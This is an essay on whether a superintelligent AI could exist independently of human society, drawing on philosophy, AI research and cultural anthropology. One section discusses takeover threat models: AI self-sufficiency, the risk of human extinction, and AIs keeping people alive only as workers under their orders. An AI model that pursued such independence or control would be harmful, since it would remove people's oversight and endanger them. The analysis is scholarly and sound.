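# Could a Superintelligent AI Exist Outside Any Society, and Does the Evidence Rule It Out?

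## What would it mean for a superintelligence to exist outside society?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have often imagined it as one machine that improves itself, surpasses its makers and then acts on the world alone. Critics answer that people need language, inherited knowledge and organisations to think and get things done, and that a machine would too. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but they are hard to establish without first defining "alone".

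The classic account of this idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, a rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence that would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (passage reproduced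 in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

The argument has a gap. Good compared his machine with any one man, but computers are designed by thousands of people in chip firms, universities and software companies, who use one another's results. A machine could be more capable than any one of them but less capable than the whole group.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of collective rather than a better brain: larger groups among primates, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and the accounting system was in that sense more intelligent than he was. They expect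 the next leap to come from billions of people working with AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, had made a similar complaint in 2017 about treating intelligence as a "brain in jar". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that no major writer on the subject thinks problem-solving can go on independently of its surroundings. He added that it matters little whether a hundred agents or one stand behind a computer system, so long as the whole pursues its goals coherently when seen from outside. If he is right, showing that a superintelligence would consist of many agents gives no reason to think it would be harmless.

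In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) also placed the machine within a society. He proposed training it much as one trains a baby, by demonstration and reinforcement and then by conversation, before teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought such machines might communicate so closely that calling them one machine or several would be a matter of definition, and he ultimately wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. The machine in the original proposal has teachers, colleagues and a supervisor, but whether it would continue to need them is an open question.

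### Superintelligence, institutions and the framework around them

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that one scale can rank all minds, since there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. The definition still works fairly well, because one can compare a system with people task by task without combining the results into one score. They also point out that every agent, human or artificial, needs a rather specific setting. A language model on a server in the desert with no power source does nothing, however good the model is. Since no agent is independent of all surroundings, the claim worth testing is that a superintelligence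 could be independent of society.

A stricter definition closes the gap in Good's argument. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology and culture of 2010, because experts with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than people. By this standard, a machine has to beat a whole research field, including its journals and laboratories. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies.

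Too broad a definition of "institution" would settle the dispute by itself. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defines institutions as systems of established social rules that structure social interactions, and his examples include money, law, table manners and language. If language is an institution, then any AI that reads a sentence is using one, and the critics would be right by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* concentrates on organisations and systems of organisations, in which people fill distinct roles and rules govern each role's tasks. The narrower sense is more useful for this dispute, so here an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that coordinates many agents, such as a market, a court, a company or a science. Language then belongs to the sociocultural framework, meaning the shared language, knowledge, norms and institutions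 within which an agent learns and acts.

### Independence in origin, in growth and in action

An AI is independent in origin if it became capable without learning from any culture. This depends only on its history, so nothing it does later can change it. Large language models are plainly not independent in origin, because they learn by predicting human text. Evans and colleagues describe every parameter in them as a compressed residue of human communication.

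An AI is independent in growth if it can keep improving without continuing help from a society. That help includes electricity, chips and repairs as well as ideas. Any of these could be a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process however much the other inputs grow. Whether growth without help would also be explosive is a separate question, which depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

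An AI is independent in action if it can achieve large effects in the world without using social institutions. An AI that could achieve such effects only by hiring people, moving money and signing contracts would lack this independence.

Critics of the idea that a superintelligence could exist outside society often draw conclusions about how AI will develop or act from how it originated. Evans and colleagues, for example, observe that language models learn from the record of human social life and conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems. That may be true, but it does not follow from the observation alone. Most adults learned to speak from their parents but no longer need them to talk. The argument also needs the premise that whatever an AI took from society runs out or becomes outdated, or that people must keep supplying something the AI cannot make for itself.

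A superintelligence designed without society in mind is a different case. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses "solipsistic" for an AI whose developers train it as though other agents were part of a fixed world. In the standard mathematical model of such training, the probability of moving from one state of the world to the next depends on the present state and the AI's chosen action, but not on its overall strategy. Once the AI is in use, people, organisations and other AIs adapt to its strategy, and the probabilities change. Trivedi and colleagues imagine rival booking systems that learn to make phantom restaurant reservations, which the restaurants respond to by overbooking. Each system does what its designers asked, yet restaurants that are officially full end the evening with empty tables. A solipsistic superintelligence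 would be deeply involved in society but bad at living in it, which is nearly the opposite of being outside it.

"Society" is ambiguous too, since it can mean human society or any society, including one made of AIs. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter considers the possibility that an intelligence explosion could end in a society of maximally intelligent individuals competing for computing resources. Genewein and colleagues describe a collective of near-identical copies that constantly share what they learn, and also a market of very different specialists. These scenarios are speculative, but they show that "intelligence needs a society" and "intelligence needs us" are different claims. An argument could prove the first even if the second is false.

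An agent can also depend on institutions without accepting their norms. A counterfeiter, for example, needs other people to trust the currency but breaks the rule that keeps it trustworthy. Hodgson notes that people obey laws partly because they fear sanctions and partly because they see the law as legitimate. An agent could respond to the sanctions without caring about legitimacy. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement coordinates people only while its participants keep accepting it. This limits how much counterfeiting a currency can survive, but it doesn't prevent an individual from counterfeiting.

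### Four cases

A castaway with a good library has left society but kept much of what society made. The books hold cumulative culture, knowledge that grows over generations because each learns from the last and adds to it. The castaway would be much worse off without this knowledge. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, doubts that any individual could design even a kayak from scratch. A castaway who has the books can keep learning for years, though slowly and with nobody to correct mistakes. Even so, books may not be enough for survival, let alone for large effects. Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, recounts how well-equipped explorers died in places where local people knew how to live.

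A company is the reverse case, powerful but thoroughly dependent on other institutions. In a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years. A large firm does outperform any one employee at many tasks, but it needs a currency, staff whom someone else has educated, and courts that will enforce its contracts even if it evades its taxes.

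A chess program can be given the rules and learn only by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its skill is then independent in origin, although people invented chess and wrote the learning program. It can improve without further lessons as long as it has a running computer. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, however, the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. It only plays chess.

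A language model trained on human text is nearly the opposite. It draws on most of what people have written down and can apply it to almost any subject. But it runs on computers that people build, power and repair, and it acts on the world through accounts, networks and firms that people own.

| Case | Independent in origin? | Independent in growth? | Independent in action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castaway with a library | No | For a while, slowly | No: uses no institutions, but achieves little |
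| Company | No | No | No |
| Self-play chess program | Yes, in its skill at chess | Yes, within chess, while the computer runs | No: no effects beyond the game |
| Language model trained on human text | No | Not at present | Not at present |

A machine could depend on society in some ways and still be what people fear. For example, it could learn everything from human books and then improve and act without anyone's help.

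It is not obvious how to test whether an AI could exist outside society. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of general AI, notes that most benchmarks test a single agent working alone. A high score on such a test doesn't show how well the system would do among others or how much it depends on them.

### Impossible, improbable, unsupported, supported

The claim that a superintelligence will exist outside society is impossible if it contradicts itself or a law of nature. It is improbable if nothing forbids it but the evidence counts against it. It is unsupported if nobody has a good reason to expect it to be true, and supported if the evidence gives such a reason. The evidence rules the claim out only if it shows that such a superintelligence is impossible or too improbable to take seriously.

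A claim can be impossible to rule out and still have no evidence for it. A wreck may lie on a square mile of seabed that nobody has surveyed, but if no record mentions a ship lost nearby, a salvage firm has no good reason to send a crew. Genewein and colleagues write that one cannot rule out a continued acceleration of AI progress. Any support for forecasting that acceleration comes from elsewhere in their report, such as the estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, and not from the fact that it can't be ruled out.

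Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway. Rapid self-improvement, if it happened, would be evidence about growth, but it would provide little evidence about whether the resulting system could do without banks.

Critics can overreach in the same way. Evans and colleagues call the idea of a solitary superintelligence "almost certainly wrong", which amounts to ruling it out. Part of their case is a short series of past transitions, all among living creatures that could not copy their own minds. These transitions give us reason to expect a social path, but they justify "almost certainly" only if machines face the same limits. Genewein and colleagues list exact copying and the high-speed sharing of experience among the ways in which machines do not. Evans and colleagues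 also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering, simulate a debate among several points of view, and that this "society of thought" accounts for their greater accuracy on hard tasks. The finding supports the idea that good reasoning has a social form, but the debate takes place inside a single model, so a solitary machine could do the same. The fact that nobody has seen such a machine is weak evidence against it unless we would expect to have seen signs of one by now.

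### Whether dependence would protect people

Whether a superintelligence could exist outside society matters because an AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive. The research group AI Impacts says a present-day kind of AI would not survive murdering all humans. People run the power plants. The specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key organisations at each step and much of the know-how in the workers' heads.

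How long that will hold is disputed. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and thinks it plausible within five to ten years. In a later exchange in Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says that full human extinction at the hands of AIs seems to require this kind of self-sufficiency, and calls it a rather late milestone. The milestone concerns a population, whose members might well trade, specialise and enforce rules among themselves. In that case they would be outside human society but would have a society of their own.

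The protection also works only if the AI foresees the consequences of losing its power stations and cares about them. Even then it covers little beyond survival, since an AI that needed workers could keep them alive and give them orders. Cotra herself asks how many people a given population of AIs would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could simply follow the AI's directions. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of human influence over the future as a catastrophe in its own right, even if people survive and prosper.

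Levy hopes that AIs would still depend on humans even after they could run their supply chain without them. He argues that groups deliberate better when their members differ, so AIs that had acquired a culture of their own would benefit from humans who think differently, and would have a reason to value human flourishing as well as human labour. The argument holds only as long as people contribute different ways of thinking that the AIs could not produce more easily among themselves.

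## Is intelligence social by its very nature?

Dependence on power stations and chip factories is a practical matter, and engineers might one day end it. Some philosophers and sociologists make a stronger claim. They hold that being intelligent partly consists in belonging to a society, so a mind outside every society is impossible in principle. When Evans and colleagues call intelligence plural, they are mostly describing how it has grown, whereas this claim is about what it is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

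1. To understand something is to follow shared norms for getting it right.
2. Shared norms exist only in a community.
3. So nothing outside a community understands anything.
4. Whatever understands nothing is not intelligent.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether norms need a community. For AI the last step matters more, and critics often leave it unstated.

### Rules and communities

The reasoning about norms comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Anyone trying to follow a rule can get it wrong, so following a rule must differ from thinking one is following it. Wittgenstein asked what that difference is.

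Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Their sums so far fit the rule for "plus", but they also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When someone asks for 68 plus 57, the person says 125. Nothing in their past answers shows that 125 continues the old rule and 5 does not. Kripke argued that nothing in their mind shows it either, since they could interpret any mental instruction in more than one way. A calculator doesn't help, because calculators break, and what counts as breaking depends on what the designer meant it to do. On Kripke's reading, that leaves the community, whose members check the answer and accept or correct it.

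Many philosophers reject the claim that following a rule requires a community. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, for example, argued that it requires a regular practice, which one person can have alone.

Even if Kripke is right, his argument doesn't show that an AI would need a society around it. He allowed that a physically isolated person, a Robinson Crusoe, can follow rules. When we say that Crusoe does so, we are applying our community's standards to him, and we could do the same for a machine on another planet. The argument is about what it means to say that something follows a rule, not about whether it can work alone. The community also doesn't have to be human. A million copies of one AI that checked one another's sums would seem to meet Kripke's requirement, even though they might all make the same mistake, as a million people might.

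### Body, childhood and culture

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used related ideas to argue that a computer could never become intelligent, since it has no body, was never a child and takes no part in a culture. As Fjelland (2020) recounts in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Dreyfus drew on Wittgenstein and on Martin Heidegger, who argued that we have the concept of a hammer or a chair only because we grow up in a culture where people handle them. Dreyfus also argued that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. For example, a cyclist who tips to the left steers left, and how sharply depends on the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this, and knowing it wouldn't help them ride. A programmer therefore can't program such a skill into a computer by asking an expert for the rules.

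That objection was a good one against programs built from rules, but it is weaker against machines that learn from examples. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, handles tacit knowledge. Expert players often can't explain their judgement of a position beyond saying that it has "good shape". But Fjelland argues that Go belongs to an idealised world, unlike the one people live in.

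He illustrates this with a story from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats patients who have terrible nightmares and believe that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. They all get worse despite the treatment. The office turns out to be in Buchenwald, the Nazi concentration camp. No study of the patients' brain chemistry would explain their condition, but their location explains it immediately.

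The observer in the story lacks a fact, which a machine could learn by reading. Fjelland needs the further claim that only someone who shares the patients' world can grasp what the fact means. He admits that few of us can put ourselves in the place of a camp prisoner, and says we understand such people only to some degree. Historians also get their partial understanding from documents. Fjelland would answer that the historian is at least in the world and a computer isn't, but that is the point in dispute.

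### Collins on joining a society

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Dreyfus overstated the body's importance, since people with severe physical disabilities still become fluent speakers. Collins thinks membership in a society is what matters. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) calls human intelligence a property of societies rather than individuals, and says that brains mostly extract knowledge from the groups around them. He thinks a person who has become fluent in a culture can follow rules in Wittgenstein's sense. In an interview with Richards, in *Artifictional Intelligence*, he suggests adding a top layer to a diagram of the brain as layers of pattern recognisers. This layer is made of the brains of everyone else in the person's social groups, so someone from a society without cricket has nothing in it to match a cricket bat.

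A case from laser physics illustrates his point. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe scientists who tried to build an early type of gas laser from circuit diagrams. They put the heavy capacitor on the bench, where it seemed to belong, and the laser failed. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which proved essential. The reason became widely understood and appeared in print only later. Until then, an AI that learned only from publications would have made the same mistake as the scientists who worked from diagrams.

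In *Artifictional intelligence*, Collins (2018) argued that nobody could foresee machines becoming embedded enough in society to be independent of human input, though he didn't say they never could. By 2024 he thought a machine might acquire a moral compass if people raised it in something like a family, and that the speech and vision it would need no longer seemed out of reach. His claim is mainly about how a machine would become intelligent, since one that has to join a society to learn might still leave it afterwards.

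It is also unclear how fully an AI would need to join a society. In his book review *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) recalls asking experts on general AI whether such an AI would need a physical or virtual robot body. Most thought a text or voice connection would probably be enough. Baum suspects they were right, but considers the matter hard to resolve.

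### A definition that mentions no society

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from the opposite end. For Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Goals come into it because, as they argue in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the intelligence of an agent with no objective would have no observable consequences. To make the definition exact, they take every environment that a computer could simulate and add up how well the agent does in each:

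$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

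AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It starts with no culture and considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computation, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. But AIXI is a consistent description of a very intelligent agent that never belonged to any society. If Legg and Hutter's use of the word "intelligence" is acceptable, an intelligence outside society is not a contradiction in terms, though this doesn't show that anyone could build one.

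Critics can fairly dispute the definition. An environment with a parliament and a free press would presumably take a very long program to specify, so it would add almost nothing to the score, and an agent that dealt very badly with people might still score very well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify the weights.

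In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such value judgements throughout the definitions of general AI they examine. They argue that "intelligent", like "healthy", both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines it must decide which behaviour is valuable. OpenAI's definition refers to "economically valuable work", which treats other work as less valuable. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. An AI could hardly pass this test without markets, so the test would exclude a superintelligence outside human institutions from the start. Legg and Hutter's definition covers skill at reaching goals but not at judging which goals are worth reaching.

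The same paper notes that writers also disagree about whether only individuals can be intelligent. Bostrom attributes intelligence to firms, academic communities and even humankind as a whole.

The social assumptions in these definitions don't show that intelligence itself needs a society. Mountains had heights before people chose the length of the metre. But the assumptions do mean that neither side can settle the question by quoting a definition.

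### Would a machine have to understand?

The two sides may only be using the same word for different things, and Collins comes close to saying so. The AI he cares about is a "social prosthesis", a machine that can take a person's place in society without anyone noticing. He writes that if AI just meant machines that think better than people in some respects, we would have had it since at least the slide rule. He expects computers to far outperform people at law exams and thinks they may surpass us in parts of molecular biology.

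A superintelligence has to exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, but it need not pass for a person. Whether it understands that work in Collins's sense makes no difference to the results. A machine that designed a pathogen without understanding biology would be just as dangerous as one that understood it. The argument from norms to understanding therefore does not rule out a superintelligence outside society, even if every step up to the third is sound. Critics also have to show that a machine without such understanding would fail at the work.

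There is some reason to think a lack of socialisation would harm a machine's performance, because some intellectual work depends on social judgement. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper by a physics professor who attacked their method. They chose not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and it looked like one more cranky paper against relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements largely through conversation in small, closed groups, which language models can't join. A machine without this judgement would waste time on bad ideas or miss good ones, and so be worse at physics. This version of the argument can therefore be tested by measuring the machine's performance.

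Collins himself is an awkward case, because he is a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and twice passed as one under questioning. Collins and Thorne add that he still lacks something when judging fringe papers, because he never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. So an outsider can learn much of a field by listening, but perhaps not all of it.

### Predictions about what machines could not do

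The critics' specific forecasts have fared badly. Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Collins partly defends him by pointing out that the machines won by a kind of calculation that grandmasters don't use. But that is also a good reason not to infer what a machine can't do from how people do it.

Fjelland argued in 2020 that computers could not pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He had asked a prize-winning chatbot, Mitsuku, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't say why. Present-day chatbots can explain that easily. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, for the human 73% of the time.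 The conversations lasted only five minutes. Collins's version of the test remains harder, because he has always wanted skilled judges and much longer questioning.

AI systems have more clearly passed Collins's favourite short test. The reader is told that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, or because "it" is too small, and has to work out what "it" refers to. When Collins spoke to Richards, Google Translate got this wrong in French, where the two nouns differ in gender and so need different pronouns. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that language models had scored over 90% on a standard set of such puzzles by 2019.

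Fjelland's more basic claim was that computers can't handle causes because they can't intervene in the world. To learn whether a water pump spreads cholera, for example, someone has to shut the pump. But an AI agent that repairs software intervenes in a similar way when it removes a suspect line and runs the program to see whether the fault has gone. Developers also train robot controllers on recordings of real robots in motion, as Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi still judged AI weak in early 2026 at questions about what would have happened if things had gone differently, but that weakness doesn't establish Fjelland's claim that general AI is impossible in principle.

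Collins and Thorne say many of these successes occur because people have written down more answers for models to absorb, which often makes the models seem cleverer. They tested this with the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning a car by switching to the third. In 2023 ChatGPT still recommended switching when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne suggest this was probably because people had discussed it online or developers had corrected it by hand. So in April 2025 they set a new version in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tried recommended switching, while all ten people whose answers they kept considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

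The result is striking, but the experiment was small. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. Collins and Thorne also predicted that models would soon solve the puzzle, because their paper would make the answer public. Success on this puzzle therefore can't refute them, though success on a new, unpublished one would count against them.

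Unsolved mathematics makes a better test, because there is no existing answer to absorb. By late 2026 AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. This is hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's view that language models reach PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought. They accept that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the procedures and only puzzles remain. They could say that mathematics with computer-checked proofs is close to that, but this would concede a large part of intellectual work and limit their claim to fields where experts still disagree about what a good answer would look like. Models still fail in other areas, and *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts these failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information.

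### Institutions as a requirement

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence and argues that progress on one doesn't automatically bring progress on the others. One requirement is "institutional intelligence". Bakshi argues that much human problem-solving happens through rules and organisations that outlast the people in them, and that a system that takes no part in them lacks something needed for civilisation-scale problem-solving. To take part, an agent must be able to reason about rules and act on them, for instance by recognising when a rule is too unclear to follow or impossible to obey. Being useful to a court or a company is not enough. Bakshi adopts a version of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, does not argue that general AI is impossible, and offers predictions that are still open.

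Two of the paper's five predictions are about institutions. One is that AI systems that are good at cultural transmission (inheriting knowledge and extending it) will also tend to be good at institutional tasks, and that these two abilities will correlate much more strongly with each other than either does with causal reasoning. Bakshi suggests measuring transmission by how well a system generalises to new fields from a few examples, and institutional skill by how well several agents coordinate. The prediction fails if, across at least ten model comparisons, causal reasoning correlates with transmission as strongly as institutional skill does, within a 95% confidence interval.

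The other prediction is that no single innovation will bring gains on several requirements at once. It fails if one innovation brings significant gains on at least three of them (for example, the link between words and things, causal reasoning and institutional intelligence) at two or more levels of description. This would have to be shown in a published comparison with at least three earlier models, reviewed by two independent groups.

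Both predictions could be proved false, unlike most claims in this dispute, but they test Bakshi's classification better than they test the need for institutions. If transmission and coordination scores rose together, that would show that the two skills tend to go together, but not that a system needs an institution to have either. The prediction about single innovations is a stronger test, because if one new training method improved institutional skill along with everything else, such skill would look like a by-product of general ability. Even then, the test would measure skill, whereas the stated requirement is participation.

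Bakshi acknowledges that the institutional requirement is not tied to any specific feature that present systems lack, and that it remains unsettled in the literature whether an individual AI without institutions would be inadequate or merely incomplete. Humans are also the only general intelligence available for study, so the evidence for several requirements drawn from anthropology, including cultural transmission, comes from people. Bakshi tries to keep only requirements that any general intelligence would have to meet, but concedes that this evidence does not fully settle what other kinds of mind would need.

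## Do humans owe their success to culture or to individual intelligence?

Even if intelligence doesn't by definition require a society, a mind without one might be weak. Many anthropologists think humans dominate the planet because of cumulative culture, and that a single human brain achieves little without it. If they are right, a machine with a far better brain but no culture might be much less powerful than people hope or fear.

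### Lost explorers

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed from Britain with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes his expedition as the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with food for three years and an extensive library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short the men left on foot, and all 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

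To eat on King William Island in winter, a hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that a seal still used it, probe its shape with a curved piece of antler, and then wait in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a tuft of down over the opening moved. He also needed clothes that kept him warm at −30 °C. The best were made from caribou skins taken in autumn, which women sewed with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned to hunt seals and make skin clothing from the local Netsilik Inuit. He and his crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

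Robert Burke and William Wills refused a similar chance in 1861, on their expedition across Australia. Aboriginal people gave them cakes made from a plant called nardoo. As Levy tells it, the explorers thought these people inferior, turned down further help and ground the nardoo themselves without first roasting the seed cases. Nardoo prepared this way satisfied hunger but depleted the body's vitamin B, and it probably hastened the explorers' deaths. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, adds the case of eight convicts who escaped from a Tasmanian prison camp in 1822. The climate was far milder than the one Franklin's expedition faced, but hunger drove the convicts to cannibalism.

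These cases work as natural experiments because the newcomers and the locals had the same kind of brain but had learned different things. The comparisons are imperfect, though. Lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men, and there were over a hundred of them to feed in a place where Inuit lived in small groups. Pride also contributed to the deaths of Burke and Wills.

Even in tidier cases, the two groups would be about equally intelligent, so comparing them would show what culture adds to a human brain but not what a much better brain would add. We therefore can't tell from Franklin's expedition whether a superintelligence in his place would also have starved.

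### Tools that people forgot

People can fail to reinvent lost tools even in a country and climate they know. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Boyd and colleagues report that the group then had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and built snow houses without the long entrances that keep heat in. The streams were full of fish, but people couldn't catch them efficiently. For about forty years they remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not work out how to make them. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

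Tasmania is a larger and more disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland, and in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) Joseph Henrich argues that over about 8,000 years its people lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. His explanation is that they had become too few to keep difficult skills alive. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last. Most copies fall short, but a few turn out better than the original, and the more people try, the better the best copy is likely to be. Average skill then changes in each generation by

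$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here N is the number of people learning from one another, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much copies vary. Skill grows only if N is larger than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. The group needs about 80 people if α is five times β, and about 1,700 if α is eight times β, as it might be for a harder skill. A population that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours will therefore lose its hardest skills first.

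Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanians may have had little need for complicated tools. Mark Collard and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers' toolkits vary more with the riskiness of their environment than with population size.

Evidence from the Pacific islands gives some support to Henrich. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tools that ten island societies used. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had only 19, fewer than Tikopia, which had a much smaller population. Societies with more people did tend to have more kinds of tools, but ten societies are too few to show how much of that trend is due to population.

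### Children and apes

If culture matters this much, people should be unusually good at learning from one another. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about physical things, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and orangutans 59%. Other tasks were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone or working out what a person was trying to do. On these, the children scored about 74% and the apes about 35%. In a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Henrich says social learning is the mental skill in which humans most exceed other species.

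The test was slightly uneven because only the children watched members of their own species. The children had also had two years of human upbringing. Human adults reason about physical things far better than chimpanzees do, so equal scores at two and a half don't show that the underlying abilities are equal.

Children copy adults even when the adults' method works poorly. In an experiment Levy describes, adults used a rake with its tines down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over, but children mostly copied the adults.

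Such faithful copying can work better than intelligence when the reason for a practice is hard to see. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but cyanide in amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over time, so a clever cook who skipped a tedious step might notice nothing wrong for years.

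### Pinker's cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a larger role. Animals and plants evolve defences such as speed, armour and poison, and their enemies evolve ways to overcome them over many generations. Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) argues that humans can overcome these defences within a lifetime by working out causes and effects. It describes Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had filled an armadillo's burrow with smoke but couldn't find where to dig. One of them knotted a vine, pushed it down the hole and twirled it while the others listened for the noise through the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

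Pinker thinks reasoning evolved together with cooperation and language, each making the others more valuable, so his theory is not about lone geniuses. People can share knowledge without losing it, as when one person teaches another to fish, whereas someone who gives away a fish no longer has it. He agrees that the Inuit depended on parkas and harpoons more than on any bodily adaptation to the cold, but he rejects the idea that cultural evolution, beyond what people ordinarily call history, had a primary role in shaping the human mind.

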